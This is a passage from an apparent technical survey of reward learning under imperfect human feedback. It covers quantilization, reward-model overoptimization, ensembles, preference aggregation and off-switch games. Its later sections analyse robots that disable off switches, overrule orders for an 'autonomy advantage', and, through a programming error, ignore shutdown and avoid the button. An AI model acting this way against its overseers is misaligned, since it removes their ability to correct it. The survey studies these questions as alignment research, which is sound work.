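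Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt. The best threshold is 1 minus the square root of the corrupt share, or about 0.968. The theorem assumes that high rewards are common enough for about 32 states to reach this threshold. The chance of picking the corrupt one is then about 1 in 32, and any of the others gives a true reward of at least 0.968. The expected reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968 = 0.94, so the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step. In general,

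loss per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(corrupt share))²

The guarantee weakens quickly. The loss can reach 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are.

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilization on a small grid. One square showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four good squares were worth 0.9 each. The table gives the average true reward per step. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

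| Good squares | Q-learning | Quantilization, threshold 0.2 | Quantilization, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. Quantilization did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs because an unlucky choice could still land on that square. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for this grid. That threshold worked well when the grid had four good squares but badly when it had one.

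Taking an occasional random action does not protect the agent if most actions lead to the corrupt state. A quantilizing agent has to choose among different sources of reward, because otherwise it may choose among many routes to the same faulty source. The simple guarantee also requires that the agent can reach every state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues give a version without this requirement, but its guarantee is often weak, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

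### How wrong the model of people may be

Real people's errors are less arbitrary than these theorems allow, so a rough model of human behavior might be good enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from demonstrations, so their results do not automatically apply to comparisons.

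A learner can be as wrong as possible about what a person wants even when its model of the person's behavior is almost correct. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. The learner sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that when θ is close to 0, the person behaves as the learner expects except for hugely overrating numbers in a tiny interval next to 1. Narrowing that interval can make the KL divergence between the person's real behavior and the assumed behavior arbitrarily small, yet the learner who sees a pick of 1 will still infer that θ is close to 1 when it is close to 0.

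Hong and colleagues prove that such a person can be constructed for any set of demonstrations if the available actions are continuous. They consider the case unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks would have to fall exactly on the actions that happen to be in the data.

Their second answer depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter. The curve must bend downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must never make the action attractive again. When this holds for both the real person and the assumed model,

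average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · KL(real behavior‖assumed behavior)

If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the bound on the typical error requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

Ordinary behavior can violate the condition. In Hong and colleagues' three-by-three maze, moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. For comparisons, the Bradley-Terry curve does bend downward as the reward gap changes. When β is 1, its curvature is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair but only 0.0003 when the gap is 8, so the corresponding bound would be very loose for pairs in which one option is much better than the other.

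In simulations, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the assumed model of the person. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were shortsighted, who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, or who were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, and most of them failed to allow properly for gravity. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play toward a model trained on these recordings, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and each change to its model moved it directly toward the correct one.

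### Which mistakes in the model are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly which errors common models of demonstrators can tolerate. The least tolerant model, which assumes that people always act optimally, has no guarantee under any error.

The Boltzmann model, which is the Bradley-Terry model's counterpart for demonstrations, does better. It makes an action's probability proportional to e raised to β times the action's long-run value. The inferred reward leads to the right optimal policies as long as the real person takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, the model must be right about everything except β.

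The first of these guarantees does not carry over to comparisons of outcomes. A demonstrator who usually takes the best action has already weighed the risks, whereas an annotator who usually picks the better of two outcomes shows which one is better but not by how much. In the earlier example with a 20% flip rate, the learner ranked three outcomes correctly and still chose the worse gamble.

Both guarantees also require the learner to know exactly how the environment responds to actions and how much the person discounts future rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error in this knowledge is not guaranteed to do little harm. In 2022, they had expected that small errors would do little harm.

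Some changes to a reward have no effect on behavior at one discount factor but matter at another. One such change assigns any number Φ to each state and adds γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor, by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. Over a long run, these additions cancel except for a constant, so demonstrations can't show whether they are part of the reward. If the learner assumes that γ is 0.99 but it is really 0.991, they no longer cancel, and a state with a Φ of 1,000 carries a penalty of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 for each visit. Since Φ can be any size, even a tiny error in γ can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

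This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues' proof that the effect of a wrong discount factor is bounded, but the two papers make different assumptions and measure error differently. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which excludes these additions. They measure error by the distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny between a faint preference and its exact opposite, and huge between two rewards that differ only in scale. They instead use a measure that is zero only if two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

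Skalse and Abate's measure is demanding because it ignores how much is at stake. With β at 1, someone who values one action 0.01 more than another picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. Confusing the two is easy and counts as a complete failure, although neither person would care much about the mistake. They acknowledge that weaker guarantees may be possible with other measures or a restricted set of rewards. A learner that only has to locate a landing pad is much safer than one that considers every possible reward function, provided that its restricted set includes the true reward.

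### Learning people's biases from data

If the standard models are wrong, a learner could try to infer people's biases along with their goals. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that knows people underestimate how long such tasks take can conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. A learner that wrongly attributes the missed deadline to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

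Because of the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still allows the mirror image, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. When some goals are known, they train a neural network to imitate how the person plans in those tasks. They then hold the network fixed and search for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behavior in the other tasks.

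In experiments, learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists know about human biases.

A known bias can even make goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the learner can infer nothing about their values from that choice. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can infer which reward is larger. The learner benefits only if its model of the person accounts for this optimism.

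In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) doubt that any single model will fit everyone. They argue that feedback depends on the person's knowledge and personality and on the setting, and that it changes as people tire or learn how the system behaves. They also point out that the simulated annotators in B-Pref are not based on research on cognitive biases or on human data. Their position paper lists research questions but does not offer a better model.

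### More sources and a set of possible rewards

Recent theory has turned to feedback that combines several imperfect sources. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider K comparisons that each receive a label from M sources, such as annotators or other AI models. For each source, they take the difference between its probability of choosing an option and an ideal annotator's probability, and add up these differences over all comparisons. They assume that the total is at most ω for every source. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, their algorithm's total regret is at most

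√(K/M) + ω

They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With K = 10,000 comparisons and ω = 50, going from one source to 100 reduces the first term from 100 to 10 but leaves the second at 50. Pooling all the labels and ignoring the bias can raise the regret to about ω√K, or 5,000.

As with R3M, the guarantee is useful only if the total error, ω, grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. If every source is off by 5 percentage points every time, ω reaches 500 after 10,000 comparisons and keeps rising in proportion. People can also falsify labels on purpose, and the limit on total error then has to hold even though they choose where the errors fall.

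When several rewards fit the feedback, a learner can keep all of them instead of picking one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much performance a learner can lose to this ambiguity in a particular use of the reward. They then choose whatever performs best under the least favorable reward that fits the feedback. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies this rule to judging which of two policies is preferable, with guarantees on how much data and computation it needs. The rule protects the learner only if the true reward is among those kept, so the learner still needs a correct account of how the feedback arose.

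## Acting on a learned reward that may be wrong

A learner that can't identify the true reward still has to act on some estimate of it. It can stop optimizing before errors in the estimate start to lower the true reward, discount scores it has reason to doubt, and choose its next questions so that the answers improve its decisions.

### How far to optimize

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized too far against a learned reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies without random errors, then fitted much smaller reward models to these labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each small model and tracked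 the gold score.

They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Best-of-n moves the policy by a KL divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, these formulas describe the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

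The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. For best-of-n, the gain grows almost in proportion to d at first, then slows and eventually falls as the second term grows. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 and falls to zero when the divergence is 25. The predicted reward keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

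More labels and larger reward models led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing.

Since the labels contained no random errors, mislabeling can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues considered a simple alternative, in which the predicted reward is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, half of any predicted gain is real. Such noise shrinks the gain but never turns it into a loss, so a decline requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as replies become more unusual.

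A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports results more favorable to the penalty. In most of its experiments, a KL penalty worked reasonably well, while training without any such limit improved only modestly on the starting policy.

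A divergence that is safe for one method may be wrong for another, because reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculated the largest possible gain in predicted reward at each divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while three common training algorithms fell well short. But at high divergence, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 replies per prompt.

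### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of all possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of the replies relevant. If the learner has M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, its average gain over the starting policy is at most

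σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The learner has no information about any other replies, so it can do no better than choose the best of these. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 ln N) above average. The divergence budget sets a similar limit, because choosing the best of N replies uses about ln N of it. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve growth of this form.

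Suppose σ is 1 and 1% of replies are relevant to each prompt. With 10,000 comparisons the gain can't exceed 3.3, and with a million it can't exceed 4.5. If the budget K is only 2, the limit is 2.0 in both cases. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

The gain from the policies that Aouad and colleagues construct levels off as K grows but never falls. The predicted reward in their proof is the average true reward given the labels, so it already allows for uncertainty. A policy's expected true reward equals its expected predicted reward, however strongly the policy optimizes this prediction. Ordinary reward models lack this property, which is one reason to adjust their scores for uncertainty.

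To test the rule, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score. Developers who rely on human labels could not tune n this way, because they have no gold score.

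For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained almost as much, 99.0%, and √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M only for the two larger models.

In the noise test mentioned earlier, random errors changed 33.6% of the labels, but √(ln M) still explained 95.1% of the variation for the smallest model and 96.3% for the middle one. In the theory too, this kind of noise changes only the constant in front of the achievable gain. But if the labels had a shared bias, such as a preference for longer replies, they would reflect a different reward. More labels and a larger budget would then increase that reward, but not necessarily the true one.

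### Using disagreement between reward models

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. The 2017 method averaged the predictions of such an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared averaging with two more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. This table applies the rules to three invented replies, each scored by five reward models:

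| Reply | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Bad, but one model overrates it | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Bad, but all five overrate it | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Averaging the models' scores ranks the second reply above the good one, and both cautious rules correct this. None of the rules detects the problem with the third reply, because the models give it similar scores.

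Coste and colleagues used a gold model to label the data and flipped 25% of the labels at random. They trained five reward models on the same labels, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, averaging the models' rewards led to overoptimization, but neither cautious rule did. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over single reward models, compared with about 30% when the labels had no errors.

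In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. With c as the degree of caution, it is

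cautious reward = −(1/c) · ln(average of e^(−c · score))

As c approaches zero, the result approaches the mean, and as c grows, it approaches the lowest score. For small c, the result is close to the mean minus c/2 times the variance, but this variance rule can be a poor approximation when scores differ widely. At c = 1, the full formula gives a score of 1.2 to the second reply in the table, while the variance rule gives −1.5, which is lower than any of the five scores. The variance rule penalizes the reply for its one unusually high score, although the other four agree.

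### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models on human labels. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 replies, they chose a different one more than half the time.

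Ensembles of reward models whose members had different pretraining worked best. On one summarization task, the summaries they selected beat the starting model's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Ensembles with shared pretraining achieved 87.3%, and single reward models averaged 85.3%. Cautious rules for combining the members' scores made little difference here, and the plain mean usually did about as well as any other rule.

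Using the lowest or middle score also requires a correction that averaging does not. Only score differences matter in the Bradley-Terry model, so one reward model could always have the lowest score because it adds a lower constant to all its scores for a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the loss that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair near zero.

Even the best ensembles failed when all members made the same mistake. In the summarization task, people had preferred slightly longer summaries, but training doubled the length, which resembles the amplification of agreement described earlier. The result for the helpfulness data is more surprising, because annotators had shown no preference for lists. About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies used a list format, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of replies did. Eisenstein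 and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way when replies are far from the training data.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble grows, the true reward from training against its mean score approaches the true reward from training against the average of all the reward models that the procedure could produce. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members, so 100 members leave about a tenth of the random part of a single model's error. Adding members doesn't reduce any bias in the average reward model.

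Another approach is to check whether a reply is unusual, instead of whether reward models disagree about it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward, based on an uncertainty estimate meant to identify replies unlike those the policy typically produces. The penalty could lower the score of an odd reply that every reward model overrates, but it would also lower the score of an unusually good one. Quantilization also guards against extreme scores, but by choosing at random among good options.

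The choice of uncertainty method may matter less than the reward model itself. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common methods on accuracy and on how well their uncertainty estimates matched their errors, and found that the model's size and initialization had the most effect.

### When the labels average over different people

A reward model can also have low uncertainty about a score that poorly summarizes what people want. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. They prove that if the data compare all pairs of options equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

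They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. It can offer three kinds of information, including details of the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The values below are invented, and everyone is assumed to always choose what is best for them.

| Information | Value to the richer 80% | Value to the poorer 20% | Average value | Average win rate |
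|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Campus life | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 0 | 20 | 4.0 | 20% |

Grant information has the highest average value but the lowest win rate, so training would suppress it. More comparisons can't correct this, because a student who values the information at 20 gives the same answers as one who values it at 3. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The fitted ranking does match the ranking by average value in some cases, such as when hidden differences add the same kind of independent, random variation to every option.

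Borda counts also give annotators a reason to lie. Suppose 60% of them rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A. B wins because it is preferred in 70% of its comparisons with the other options, compared with 60% for A. If the larger group falsely ranks C above B, B's share falls to 40% and A wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a distribution of values for each option. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability of preferring A to B is

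Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible values. In the college example, this second version could put grant information at the top of the scale with a probability of 20% and at the bottom with a probability of 80%. That reproduces the win rate for every pair. Single scores can't, because essay advice always beats campus life, yet both beat grant information exactly 80% of the time. The split distribution reveals that people disagree about the grant information, and unlike disagreement within an ensemble, it doesn't narrow as the data grow.

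The researchers tested this on Anthropic's dataset, in which some labels judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on both kinds together, without marking which was which, and measured how much of the variation in value the reply itself explains. The result was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined result shows that the method detected that information was missing.

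They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. The last two rows are for the version with a fixed list of values.

| Reward model | Labels | Favored the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
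| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, using the lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each reply by the low end of its predicted score distribution, which penalizes replies that are good by one standard and terrible by another. Predicting the distribution did not help by itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on these scores. Judging replies this way would also rank the grant information last, since most students have no use for it. The rule makes sense when low scores represent serious harm rather than mild boredom.

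### Choosing whom to ask

A learner can also reduce its uncertainty by collecting more labels. In earlier experiments, choosing which clips to show annotators helped little. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the learner choose when to ask and which annotator to ask. In its model, the hidden utility bandit, an agent uses each turn either to take an action, whose reward it never sees, or to have an annotator compare two outcomes. Annotators share the same preferences but differ in cost and in their rationality parameter β, which the agent knows.

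In one example, a system recommends conferences to a student who wants relevant papers. Applied papers are worth 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% applied papers and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% applied papers and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applied papers were worth 6, the second conference would have the higher average, even though the ranking of the paper types would stay the same. The system therefore has to learn the size of the gaps between the paper types' values.

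The agent's algorithm, active teacher selection, keeps a probability for each possible set of values and plans several steps ahead, comparing what it might learn from an answer with what it loses by asking. Across 20 versions of the task, it earned more than agents that gathered labels for a fixed period and then stopped learning. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because those agents could ask only a professor with a β of 0.01, whose answers are barely better than a coin toss. Active teacher selection usually failed to find the best conference when it could choose when to ask but not whom.

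The second experiment simulated a COVID-19 vaccine trial, with medical tests as the "annotators". The options were a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test costing $42 and a more accurate laboratory test costing $62. Active selection found the best vaccine using few expensive tests. A policy that never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial but did not learn which vaccine was best.

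The most accurate annotator is not always the most informative. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) confirm this by calculation and simulation in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*. An annotator who never makes mistakes picks the better option whether it is slightly or vastly better. One who sometimes errs does so more often when the options are close, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. The following table shows roughly how many labels a learner needs to estimate a gap of 3 with a standard error of 0.5, if it knows β and the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model.

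| β | Chance of choosing the better option | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.7% | 160,000 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 1,600 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 82 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 410 |
| 4 | 99.9994% | 41,000 |

The best annotator for estimating the size of the gap between two rewards is right about 92% of the time. Freedman and colleagues say that a professor with a β of 0.01 is sometimes more informative than one with a β of 50. This is true for estimating the size of a gap, but the noisier professor, with a β of 0.01, would need to give far more answers than the 1,000 steps in each experiment allow.

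Barnett and colleagues found that accurate annotators are more useful at the start, when it is still unclear which option is better. Less accurate annotators become more useful once that is fairly certain and the learner has to estimate how much better the option is. In a simulated restaurant recommendation task with 21 annotators, whose β ranged from 0 to 4, the learner chose whichever annotator was expected to reduce its error most. After 100 questions, this method had learned the reward more accurately than always asking the most rational annotator or choosing one at random.

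The advantage depends on why annotators make mistakes. If someone always knows which option is better but clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, they pick the better option 90% of the time whether the gap between the options is 1 or 10, so their errors reveal nothing about its size. Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of β could correlate with education or cultural background, in which case the algorithm would consult some groups less often and miss what they know.

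## When a learner should defer to a person who makes mistakes

People also give feedback by objecting to what a system is about to do, or by switching it off. The system then has to decide whether to obey someone who may be wrong. Always obeying would repeat the person's mistakes, but if the system overrules the person whenever its own estimate disagrees, nobody can correct the errors in that estimate.

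### A reward that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot's goal is always to maximize the person's reward, but it has to find out what that requires. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to get coffee for that person, not for itself.

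The person benefits when the robot learns, so they have a reason to teach it. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But a robot that saw this might make 90 more staples, worth 45.9, instead of 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better by making one of each, which a learner that doesn't account for teaching would treat as a small mistake.

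Some goals are hard for a learner to tell apart when the person isn't trying to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is best under two goals, a learner that sees the person take it can't be certain which goal the person has, even if the person is perfectly rational.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot can act without permission, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, because the person allows good actions and stops harmful ones. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or harmful, even if it is confident that the action is good.

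Mistakes by the person weaken this argument. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, so acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person gives the wrong answer at rate ε,

value of asking = 0.6 · (1 − ε) · 10 − 0.4 · ε · 10 = 6 − 10ε

The first term comes from good actions that the person allows, and the second from bad actions that the person allows by mistake. Asking is better than acting only when ε is below 0.4.

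More generally, if the robot believes the action is good with probability p, asking is worth 10(p − ε) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). When p is at least one half, asking is better if ε is less than 1 − p. The robot should therefore ask as long as the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Ask someone who never errs | Ask someone who errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
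|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 40% |
| 80% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 20% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

The threshold also depends on how bad the bad outcome is. If its value is −500 instead of −10, a robot that is 99% confident should ask as long as the person's error rate is below about 34%. When the bad outcome is mild, even a very low error rate can make asking the worse choice. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an assistant thinks a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if the answers are always right, but booking without asking is better once more than about 1.2% of the answers are misleading. At 2%, the assistant might still ask, but it would book the hotel whatever the user answered.

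Neth concludes that the off-switch game doesn't achieve its purpose, which was to let designers rely on deference because they can't write down the right reward. When a person's answers may be wrong, whether the system defers depends on its prior beliefs about what people want, and those are probably just as hard to specify as the reward.

People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this with the same kind of formula as the Bradley-Terry model, in which the person allows an action of value U with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βU)). If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

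advantage of waiting = σ² · β · (average of P(1 − P)) − |μ| · (probability that the person overrules the robot)

The first term measures how closely the person's decision follows the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the person pressed the switch at random. When σ is zero, the first term disappears, so a robot that is certain of the reward has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the person is not fully rational.

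A robot should sometimes ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible. Excess uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

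### When neither side sees everything

Deferring can be a mistake even when the person reasons perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in which an assistant has a program for deleting a user's files. The user knows the computer's operating system version, and the assistant knows whether the program is legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

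| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the program is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is then 1. Running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code raises the average to 1.75.

If the assistant could tell the person everything it knew, always deferring would again be optimal. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies, such as giving the person more information or letting the two exchange short messages, sometimes make the assistant defer less. They also note that the original game's main results hold only if asking the person doesn't reduce the payoff. In the earlier table, a robot that is 99% confident gains only 0.1 from asking a perfect judge, so asking would not be worthwhile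 if the interruption reduced the payoff by more than that.

### Robots that overrule orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders. It can follow each order literally, or use all the orders so far to infer what the person values and do whatever seems best. The extra reward it earns over literal obedience is called the "autonomy advantage". For the best possible robot with a correct model of the person, this advantage is never negative on average, and is zero only if the person is perfectly rational. The robot must sometimes disobey to gain anything, and eventually it follows an order only when the order is the best choice.

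Milli and colleagues simulated people who ranked ten actions by ten features and gave orders with a rationality parameter β of 0.5. The robot inferred the preferences that made those orders most probable. It earned more reward than a robot that always obeyed, and it obeyed less often as it learned. When people were less rational, the robot's eventual advantage was larger but took longer to reach, because their orders were less informative.

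A wrong value of β made no difference to this robot, because it only rescales the inferred preferences. When the robot's model left out features that people care about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had obeyed every order literally. Suppose its model covers price and speed but not noise. If someone orders it to use a slow, expensive and quiet machine because a baby is asleep, the order looks like a mistake to the robot. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than literal obedience.

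The researchers therefore propose a trial period. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often a model based on just one order would have led it to the same action. If the model is correct, the actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot stays obedient. In the simulations, this check improved results when the model lacked features and did no harm when it was complete.

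### Mistakes in the robot's own program

Uncertainty does not help if it is about the wrong possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain, but the risky option looks better either way, so no order can change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. In 5% of all cases, it takes the risky option when that option is worth −50. This lowers the average outcome by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add to it.

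Programming the robot to shut down on command fixes this example. The person orders the safe option and shuts down any robot that takes the risky one, which gives an average reward of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the button works, it will, and the losses return. Carey also considers giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would expect to get by continuing. This fails if the robot benefits even slightly from avoiding the button.

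The trial period can also miss programming errors. Suppose the robot records a better action and a worse one as the same action. It predicts every order correctly, passes the trial, and then always performs the worse action. Carey wants shutdown to depend on a small module that engineers can verify, so that shutdown works even when other parts of the system are wrong.

### Fully updated deference

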